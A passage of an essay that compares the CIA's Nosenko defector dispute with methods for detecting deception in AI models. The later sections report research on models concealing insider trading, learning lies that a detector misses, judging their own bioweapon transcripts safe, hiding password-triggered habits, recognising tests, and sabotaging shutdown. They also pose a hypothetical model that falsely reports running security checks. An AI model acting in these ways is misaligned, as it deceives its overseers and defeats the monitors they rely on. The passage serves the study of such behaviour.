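Solie and other defenders of Nosenko thought the KGB would not have given up so much valuable information to make a false defector believable. In Jervis's terms, they treated the information as an index.

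Nosenko provided names or leads for 238 Americans and about 200 other foreigners in whom the KGB had taken an interest, with varying success. He also gave information on about 2,000 KGB officers. Solie's friendly questioning produced at least nine new counterintelligence cases for the FBI. The hostile interrogators had obtained less because they cared more about making Nosenko confess than about learning what he knew.

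Nosenko also told the CIA about hidden microphones in the American embassy in Moscow, identifying the offices, the microphones' locations and the conversations the KGB had overheard. Bagley thought the KGB lost nothing by this, because Golitsyn had already said that the embassy was bugged. But Golitsyn had given only a general warning, and it was Nosenko's details that persuaded the State Department to tear out the walls. In spring 1964, weeks after the CIA locked Nosenko up, searchers found 52 microphones, 47 of which still worked.

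Bagley's side could discount almost any information from Nosenko. They said that the KGB had lost nothing by letting him repeat operations another defector had already reported, and that nobody could confirm the operations he alone reported. Spee's witch judges had reasoned about Gaia in much the same way. In 1964 the division also told its superiors that Nosenko had produced almost no intelligence on Soviet policy and military affairs. According to an internal dissent published by The Black Vault, this was incorrect, and nobody had consulted the three officers with the experience to judge.

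The weakness of this criterion is that the examiner has to guess how much the adversary would sacrifice for a deception. A KGB protecting a mole at the top of the CIA might have been willing to give up 52 microphones. Disclosures that badly damage the adversary are evidence against deception, but a source who reveals little of value may be a genuine defector who knows very little, so minor disclosures are not good evidence of deception.

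Heuer thought that both sides judged Nosenko in isolation and so missed the best argument about how much the KGB would have had to give away. The deception theory required the KGB to be sacrificing secrets through a dozen sources at once. One officer began to doubt the theory when he learned that a senior East European officer had been giving the CIA important Warsaw Pact military documents for years. The most committed believers concluded instead that the mole must be even more important than they had thought.

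### Predictions that could fail

Heuer's fifth criterion is the one scientists use. An examiner predicts what will happen if the source is deceptive, writes the prediction down and waits to see whether it comes true. This makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. The method works only if there is still something to observe and the examiner is willing to find out that he is wrong.

Nobody tested the case against Nosenko this way at the time, but it implied several predictions. His interrogators expected him to confess, since they had complete control over him and thought they knew his mission. He didn't, but that was fairly weak evidence that he was genuine, because a well-trained plant might also have held out. They also expected his leads to point to agents who were no longer useful to the KGB. Some did, but others led to valuable agents.

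They also expected to find the high-level mole that the theory required, but they did not. Golitsyn named five CIA employees and said that there might be 30 Soviet agents in the agency. He had originally told the CIA about only one, known as Sasha, whose surname began with K. When shown a list of names, he picked Klibanski, the birth name of an officer called Peter Karlow. The FBI investigated Karlow and found in 1963 that he was not Sasha, but the CIA forced him to resign anyway, and Congress later compensated him. Sasha turned out to be Igor Orlov, a contract agent who had stopped working for the CIA in 1961. Investigators even suspected David Murphy, the head of the Soviet division, who had become convinced that Nosenko was a plant.

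Golitsyn's prediction that another defector would follow him came true, but it was a poor test because another defector was likely to turn up eventually, whether or not the KGB sent one. His more specific prediction, that this defector would try to discredit him, failed because Nosenko never spoke badly of Golitsyn.

Golitsyn may also have picked up some of his ideas from his questioners. In August 1962 he reportedly told them that the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China was real. One of them speculated that it was a Soviet deception, and soon Golitsyn was presenting this as his own view. Royden suspects that Golitsyn's claims about moles grew out of Angleton's expectations in the same way. If so, Angleton was wrong to treat Golitsyn's agreement as confirmation, just as inquisitors were wrong to do so when suspects repeated details from the questions they had been asked.

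### When every source belongs to the plot

Believers called the supposed Soviet scheme the master plot, and critics later called it the monster plot. The CIA's *The Monster Plot* (1976), an internal study led by the retired officer John Hart, describes how the theory affected the ordinary practice of checking one source against another.

Suppose a second, independent source confirms 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 9. But if one authority in Moscow controls both sources, it can have the second confirm the first one's false reports as often as its true ones. The ratio then falls to 1, and the examiner learns nothing from a confirmation about whether a report is true. Hart's team wrote that, under the theory, "there were by definition no longer any valid independent sources".

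The CIA's Soviet division counted confirmation of Nosenko's information against him. In 1964 Nosenko urged the CIA to recruit two old friends, Vladimir Suslov at the United Nations in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev at UNESCO in Paris. Both men drank heavily and enjoyed living in the West, and the CIA had reliable information from elsewhere that they might be open to an approach. The division took this information as support for its suspicion that the KGB was offering them as bait.

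If any source might be saying what Moscow told him to say, Golitsyn might have been doing so too. Believers exempted him because he agreed with the theory, and then cited his agreement as evidence for it. In early 1962 the CIA received a diagnosis that Golitsyn had a "paranoid personality". According to the CIA study, officers worried that this might interrupt his debriefing, but not that it might affect his theories. Angleton's staff also had no Russian linguist available for either defector's case. They relied on translations of Nosenko's material and talked to Golitsyn in English, which he did not speak fluently.

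Hart's team found that the CIA's clandestine service had lacked four things for dealing with Soviet defectors and prospective agents:

- explicit written criteria for judging whether they were genuine
- written procedures for collecting, analysing and evaluating the counterintelligence information they gave
- written procedures for assessing them psychologically
- a broad, systematic collection of data on the psychology of Soviet agents.

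Bagley's report set out its own test of coherence and consistency, but the test ignored the value of what Nosenko had revealed. Bagley also relied on a technique he called "mirror reading", which Hart's team never found defined in the thousands of pages they searched. It may have meant taking a defector's statements to reveal the opposite of what they said. Angleton preferred to explain his theory aloud and never wrote a complete, documented version. Nobody could easily show that either man was wrong, because neither had committed himself to a claim others could check.

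The CIA study concluded that Nosenko was genuine from the start and that the doubts about him were "of our own making". It is less reliable on the damage the theory did. Hart's team said they had not had time to examine the effect on other operations in depth, so they described a few cases. They admitted that nobody knew how many more agents and defectors the CIA might otherwise have gained. Heuer also thought Hart was so appalled by the treatment of Nosenko that he barely answered Bagley's arguments. A later study by Jack Fieldhouse, in 1981, answered them point by point.

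### Bagley's case

Bagley never accepted the verdict. Goulden (2007), reviewing Bagley's book *Spy Wars*, says Bagley argued his case strongly. Another reviewer, in *A Ghost of the Cold War*, found it impossible to read the book without doubting Nosenko. Volodarsky and the former KGB officer Gordievsky called Bagley the greatest expert on the case, if only because he had met Nosenko in 1962. Having met him, Bagley knew things that later investigators didn't, but he also had more to lose if he was wrong.

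His best evidence was what Nosenko said about Oswald. Oswald had been a radar operator in the US Marines before he went to the Soviet Union in 1959. Nosenko said the KGB had not interviewed Oswald about his military service, or even checked that he was not an American spy before letting him stay. Nosenko was certain he knew the whole story. In 1978 Hart defended Nosenko before Congress but described this part of his testimony as "incredible" and suggested ignoring it. Hart thought the KGB might have withheld information from Nosenko. Heuer found this hard to accept, since Nosenko plausibly claimed to have seen the file. He called the Oswald account the most significant remaining mystery, and suggested that Nosenko might have exaggerated his access or that Americans might have misjudged how the KGB would treat such a minor defector.

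Bagley also pointed to a KGB travel order for the search for Cherepanov, which Nosenko had brought to Geneva. It gave his rank as lieutenant colonel, as he had falsely claimed, when he was really a captain. KGB rules also required him to hand it in before he travelled again. If the KGB issued the order with the false rank, a bad memory cannot explain it. Nosenko might have forged or altered it himself, since he had once used false KGB documents to get medical treatment under another name, but that is only a guess.

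These problems are good reasons to distrust some of what Nosenko said, but weaker reasons to think the KGB controlled him, because a genuine defector can lie to make himself seem important. Bagley's opponents sometimes made the reverse mistake by treating Nosenko's valuable leads as a reason to believe everything else he said. The microphones made it more likely that he had really defected, but they did not show that the KGB had ignored Oswald.

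Overall, the evidence favours Nosenko. Later KGB defectors and sources reported that his defection had genuinely upset the KGB, and none described a deception on the scale that the theory required. To dismiss them all as part of the plot, a believer in the theory would have to suppose that the KGB was deceiving nearly all its own officers for decades.

At a 2012 conference, Bagley defended Angleton as a sceptic rather than a paranoid (*Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions*, Hoffman and Ostermann 2014). He said that at least two real moles had worked inside the CIA in Angleton's time. Veterans quoted by Royden say that suspicion paralysed operations against the Soviet Union, but Bagley denied this. He also called the usual account of Loginov's case "badly misreported". The real moles show that Angleton had something to look for, but not that Nosenko came to protect them.

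Bagley also thought that the CIA had overcorrected after Angleton left in 1974. He said that colleagues dismissed suspicion as "sick-think" and gave sources the benefit of the doubt, and that the CIA later discovered that all its sources in Cuba had been under Cuban control. An unsigned introduction to Heuer's article similarly says that his persuasive defence of Nosenko contributed to years of reluctance to suspect even Aldrich Ames. The Washington Free Beacon's *Aldrich Ames and the Enemy Within* agrees that the CIA's operations directorate did not want to consider that it might have a traitor in its ranks.

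This is plausible, though it is hard to separate the effect of Angleton's memory from the CIA's other failures in the Ames case, such as leaving the search to one investigator. It also does not count against the verdict on Nosenko, because the CIA could have cleared him and still looked carefully for moles. Instead, the CIA's general suspicion of deception depended on its opinion of one defector, and changed when that opinion did.

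### A model with unexplained lapses

Heuer thought a complete analysis needed all five criteria. Suppose a company tests an AI model on 2,000 programming tasks. In 40 of them, the model says it ran a security check, but the log has no record of one. One auditor suspects the model is deliberately hiding security flaws, and another thinks it is careless.

The auditors can start with motive. If training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, it may have learned to say it had run checks that it had skipped. But other models with similar training would have the same incentive, so the auditors need to know how often those models make false claims. An incentive to save effort also doesn't give the model a reason to sabotage code.

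Before counting the lapses as anomalies, the auditors should check that the log is accurate, as the CIA should have checked its transcripts. If the model ran the check in 22 cases and the log failed to record it, 18 lapses remain. If 15 of those come from very long tasks, the model may have lost track of what it had done, and the 15 lapses may reflect one problem. The two auditors should then each pick the lapses they think matter most, and both should have to explain every lapse picked.

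They might also ask a second model to judge the first. Its opinion is useful only if they have tested it on cases where they know the answer, and if it does not share the first model's blind spots. The repaired log is a better way to tell whether a check took place, although it cannot show why the model skipped one. If they conclude that the first model is deceptive, they should not suspect another model just because it judged the first model's code to be sound. The CIA suspected Loginov in this way because he supported Nosenko.

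The cost criterion would help if the model had pointed out serious flaws in its own code that reviewers had missed, because a saboteur would lose something by doing this. A saboteur might still report ten flaws to protect an eleventh, so the auditors would have to judge how much the ten were worth to it. It would lose little by doing ordinary good work on the other 1,960 tasks. If the model had reported no such flaws, that would not show sabotage, because a careless model would also miss its own flaws.

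Finally, the auditors can make a prediction that could fail. A saboteur should skip more checks when it has reason to think nobody will read the log, while a careless model should skip about as many either way. The auditors give the model 400 new tasks and tell it in half of them that a reviewer will read the log. They agree beforehand on what would count as a clear difference. They estimate an 80% chance of seeing one if the model is a saboteur and a 10% chance if it is careless, since being told about a reviewer might make even a careless model try harder. If they began with a 10% suspicion of sabotage, a clear difference would raise it to about 47%, and no clear difference would lower it to about 2%.

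These figures assume that the model does not recognize the test. If a saboteur probably would recognize it, finding no difference would hardly lower the suspicion, and the auditors would need a better test before clearing the model.

Heuer thought the Soviet division should have assigned an officer to argue for Nosenko's innocence as soon as serious doubts arose about the case against him. The company could do the same by giving a second team the raw logs before anyone has written a verdict and asking it to find the best innocent explanation for every lapse.

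## How AI models differ from the people these methods were built for

CIA officers disagreed about Yuri Nosenko for years, but they all assumed that he either worked for the KGB or did not, and that he knew which. Inquisitors assumed much the same about heretics. This assumption is less safe with an AI model. Examiners using the old methods also assumed that they had only one copy of the subject, that few subjects had studied the method, that questioning left a person's character largely unchanged, and that money, fear, shame or loyalty could influence him.

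### Whether a model has a belief to hide

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet show that a deception detector works on the cases that matter most, those of strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty, which requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

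An agent can mislead others without deceiving them strategically. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine as if it needs the toilet and then go out and play, because whining has got it outside before. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think, and he is the only one of the four who is clearly deceiving strategically. The dog's owner could test it by looking plainly sceptical when it whines. If it whines just the same, it has probably learned a habit. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may also have learned only a habit.

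Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model intends to deceive. In one test from MASK, a set of honesty tests for models, the model plays a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was secure, but it also described its own upright posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would count this as dishonest, though Gemini may not have been trying to deceive anyone. When told to stop role-playing, Gemini nearly always dropped the characters in these tests. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise. They think the instruction had changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its answer an honest mistake. Inquisitors seldom had to worry that accusing a man of heresy would change his beliefs in this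 way.

People usually work out what someone believes from what that person does and wants. If a hungry dog walks past an open cupboard, it probably does not know there is meat inside. With a model, the examiner may be unsure of both its aims and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two could explain the same behaviour. If the model can only converse, the examiner also has no actions to compare with its words. This is easier with models that use tools. For example, AISI could compare Mythos 5's attacks with its answers about the person it was attacking.

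Cooney and colleagues partly met the objection by training models whose hidden beliefs carried over to new tasks. An earlier model, which other researchers had trained to secretly believe that its user was a woman, assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Beliefs matter to an examiner because a single harmful act may be a one-off mistake, whereas a model that knows it has a harmful goal is more likely to try again. But even an honest model could have a harmful goal that it is not aware enough of to report. Uncertainty about a model's beliefs makes the examiner's task harder, and the examiner still has to look for harmful conduct directly.

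### From a false statement to a deceptive aim

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and keep quiet, which looks like a plan to deceive, although nothing in the machine favours misleading anyone. Shkolnikov describes four mistakes researchers can make when they infer a deceptive aim from a deceptive output, and tests for each with two openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6.

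A model that reports an earlier secret choice may never have made one. Shkolnikov showed models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and had them reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and so the same internal state, so no run could contain its own secret choice. Yet when he asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When he instead wrote a secret choice into the instructions, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, which shows that they could keep a secret if there was one. A model that reasons privately before replying could make a real choice if it can still read that reasoning later.

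A model may also give a false answer that was not its most probable one. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a separate rule then picks one, often partly by chance. Shkolnikov asked Gemma and Qwen yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. The rule could have picked the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about one in five answers in those cases was false. Some of these false answers were picked even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

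A model that favours a false answer may simply be wrong. To test whether models favour false answers partly to mislead someone, Shkolnikov adapted a well-known scenario in which a trading system called Alpha buys shares after an illegal tip, and its manager, Amy, asks whether it had inside information. In some versions Amy already knows about the tip, so a denial cannot fool her. The models leaned more towards denial when she did not know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This resembles the test with the sceptical dog owner, and it is evidence that the models were not just saying something false out of habit. But the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, and only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively.

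Shkolnikov concludes that none of his experiments shows that the model itself has a deceptive objective, since the prompt or the training data could have supplied it. Explicitly telling the models to conceal the tip raised their preference for concealment more than giving them a motive did, by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

Requiring an examiner to know where an aim came from is a very demanding standard. The FBI could arrest Ana Montes for spying for Cuba without knowing where her sympathy for the country came from. For a model, the source matters mainly because it affects what the examiner should expect next. An aim that comes from one prompt may disappear when the prompt is removed, while one learned in training may appear in any context.

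### Copies, saved states and recordings

Shkolnikov could save a model's state partway through a conversation and restore it before each new question, so no question affected the answer to another. Nobody could restore Nosenko to his state before his years of hostile interrogation.

Shkolnikov also measured what a model was inclined to say without waiting for it to speak. If D is the deceptive answer and T the truthful one, the measure is

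preference for deception = P(D) / (P(D) + P(T))

If the model gives the lie a probability of 0.2 and the truth 0.6, its preference for deception is 25%, the lie's share of the combined probability, although most transcripts would show an honest answer. If a lie had a probability of one in 1,000, an examiner would need about 3,000 restarts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but could read its probability from the model immediately. Reading probabilities works best for short, fixed answers, because a long lie can be worded in too many ways to add up all their probabilities.

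*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for examining a model's internals as well. A model that maintains a consistent false story probably has to represent the truth somewhere, and an examiner might be able to read it. Smith and colleagues are less sure that different deceptions have anything in common inside the model. A chess program may often use the same kind of trap without any part that represents the trap, because each move comes from a new search. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that a probe may react to villains, high stakes or role-play instead of deception, and they built honest test texts with such features.

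Copying can also help the subject. FAR.AI trained a model that accurately judged whether transcripts were safe, except those in which the same model had helped with biological weapons. It always called those safe, even though the transcripts had no labels showing who had written them. An examiner who uses one copy to check another therefore also needs an independent check. FAR.AI points out that a simple probe has no goals that a deceptive model could appeal to.

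Another of its models always used the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and denied doing so unless the questioner gave a password. An examiner could find this habit without asking the model about itself, by giving it many physics questions and counting how often the word appears. Being able to copy a model and record its answers makes the examiner's task much easier, but the examiner still has to work out what the behaviour means.

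### A subject that may have read the manual

The Germans briefed Johannes Dronkers on what to expect at the London Reception Centre. A model may be more thoroughly prepared, because developers train models on huge collections of text that can include published tests, their answers and papers discussing the results.

Test material has been getting into training data for years. The training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, included part of LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) mentions this as a case where leaked test data explained a high score, but OpenAI's analysis had found a negligible effect. So a model does not necessarily gain from having a test in its training data.

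A model might learn what examiners look for in tests of honesty, as well as the right answers. Shkolnikov kept the names Alpha and Amy from a scenario published by other researchers in 2023. The models he tested may have been trained on that paper, including its finding that the trader often conceals the tip. He wrote 23 other versions with different names and wording, but the plot is still recognisable. A model can also recognise the style of a test it hasn't seen. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of whoever had written the MASK instructions, it very often answered "AI safety researcher". It seldom gave that answer for instructions from real users.

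This makes the task harder and adds to the problem of evaluation awareness. Unlike MI5, a developer can search the training data for the test and remove it. An examiner can also write new tests, keep them private and compare the results with those from the published tests. If a model behaves much better on the published tests, the examiner should trust the private ones more.

### When the examiner trains the subject

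Visionaries learned to behave as Gerson's followers expected. A developer can cause this kind of learning directly in a model by using a lie detector's verdicts in training. The model may then become more honest, or it may learn to tell lies that the detector misses.

To test which happens, Cundy and Gleave wrote about 65,000 examples in which an assistant could answer truthfully or deceptively. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The simulated reviewers preferred a lie unless the detector exposed it, so an undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

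If the detector catches a share *t* of lies and the model cannot predict which ones, a lie earns 2(1 − *t*) − *t*, or 2 − 3*t*, on average. This is more than the 1 point for telling the truth only if *t* is below one third. Yet models that learned by trying out their own answers lied in over 85% of cases even when the detector caught well over half of all lies, because they had learned the kinds of lie it missed. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of one model's answers were deceptive, compared with 8% with a detector that caught 95%.

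The detector caught about 91% of lies when allowed to flag 1% of honest answers, but only about 68% when allowed to flag 0.1%. A company that reduces false alarms to save its reviewers' time could therefore end up training its model to deceive them.

Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers, without trying out their own, stayed mostly honest. One of them, trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies, lied 15% of the time. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model also limited lying. When the researchers weakened it, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and with a very weak penalty the answers all followed the same odd template.

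*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a more direct method, which trains models to move their activations to the side of a probe's boundary that counts as good. When the researchers left the probe unchanged, models learned to satisfy it while still complying with harmful requests. When they kept updating the probe as the model changed, behaviour improved. Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. A new probe could still tell the model's honest answers from its dishonest ones almost perfectly, so the training had not hidden the difference.

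| Condition | Favours honesty | Favours evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lies the detector catches | Above about 90% | Below about 70% |
| What the model learns from | Fixed examples | Its own trial and error |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | Strong | Weak |
| Probe, when training adjusts activations directly | Updated throughout | Left unchanged |

The honesty result is encouraging but limited, because MASK includes the role-play tests that Smith and colleagues criticised and the researchers used only 100 of its prompts. Their method also had strange effects when they used it against harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish".

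The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against such tools "the most forbidden technique", because it could teach models to defeat them. The danger depends partly on how a model can evade detection. Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model's activations, so the trained model could evade it only by choosing different words. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a finding that a probe can stay largely reliable even when training uses its score, as long as training does not adjust the model directly through the probe. FAR.AI likewise expects that a model would have trouble learning to hide deception from a probe through ordinary training, because it needs its existing internal representations to do its work.

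Developers can change the model they are judging, which makes it easier to produce an honest model but harder to know whether they have done so. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector out of training. That detector can still be wrong, but the model has not been trained against it.

### Money, fear, shame and loyalty

American adjudicators ask about debts, drinking and relatives abroad because these have led people to betray secrets. A model has none of them. Smith and colleagues note that observers can usually guess what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most cases, but researchers still dispute what drives, if any, a model has. They also note that interrogation works partly because lying tends to put people under stress. An examiner who threatens a model or offers it a pardon does not know whether the threat or offer matters to the model.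 OpenAI's confessions avoid this difficulty by relying on rewards in training instead of shame.

People can also easily read a human motive into behaviour that has a simpler explanation. In one study, some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down even after being told to allow it, which looked like self-preservation. Gupta and colleagues point to a later investigation that traced much of this behaviour to unclear instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

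Shkolnikov tried to separate two possible incentives, Alpha's profits and the model's own score. He told the models that the profits were fictional and that he would score their performance separately. The score changed their preference for concealment by about 6 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 for Alpha's profits. He treats this as exploratory because the two incentives were not equally large and the models did not reliably register the profits.

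AI models lack familiar motives, which mostly makes their intentions harder to judge, but a developer can at least look up what training rewarded. Nobody had such a record of how Aldrich Ames came to think of selling secrets. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. A developer can see from the record of rewards how this came about, but not whether the model was hiding a reason or had merely picked up a habit.

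### The dispute over human terms

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers use words such as "scheming" too freely. It compares their work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people thought she was inventing phrases. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

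Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming, including striking anecdotes and missing control conditions. "Pretending" and related words appear 137 times in one well-known paper. A person who pretends keeps a real identity in mind alongside the false one, but it is unclear whether a model has a real identity. They compare a model to an actor, who may play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. They also suggest replacing alarming stories with harmless ones. A model with conflicting instructions might waver between two desserts just as it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, but nobody would treat the dessert experiment as evidence of a threat.

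This is a good way to find out what causes the behaviour, but the behaviour can still be harmful. Blocking a shutdown can do damage, unlike choosing a dessert. Comparing the model to an actor is also reassuring only if its actions stay within the performance, and Mythos 5's attacks reached real people.

*Trilemma* (2026) defends describing models in human terms because this helps people predict what they do. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals when this explains its behaviour well. Inferring an AI agent's goal from the first half of a task makes forecasts of the second half much more accurate. The paper makes no claim about mental states, and it says that the agents' written reasoning fluctuates too much to show reliably what they believe at a given moment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees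 that human terms can be useful, but says that using them is not evidence that a model has intentions.

Gupta and colleagues would keep the terms and ask for evidence to match each claim. To show how much depends on method, they rescored the same model answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, and the share judged misaligned moved from 3.7% to 12.9%. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, call an output deceptive if it systematically gives people false beliefs, whatever produced it. They reserve "strategic" for cases with evidence that the system has an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance that objective, and chooses its output for that reason. This distinction lets an examiner report a harmful falsehood without first deciding whether the model has a mind.

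Human terms are most useful when they lead to a prediction, but they become most misleading when an examiner also assumes that the model has the rest of a human character. An examiner who decides that a model is a schemer may take every answer as confirmation, as clergy did with the supposed heresy of the Free Spirit. If he instead writes that the model hid the tip because Amy did not know about it, he can test this by telling Amy and seeing whether the model still hides it.
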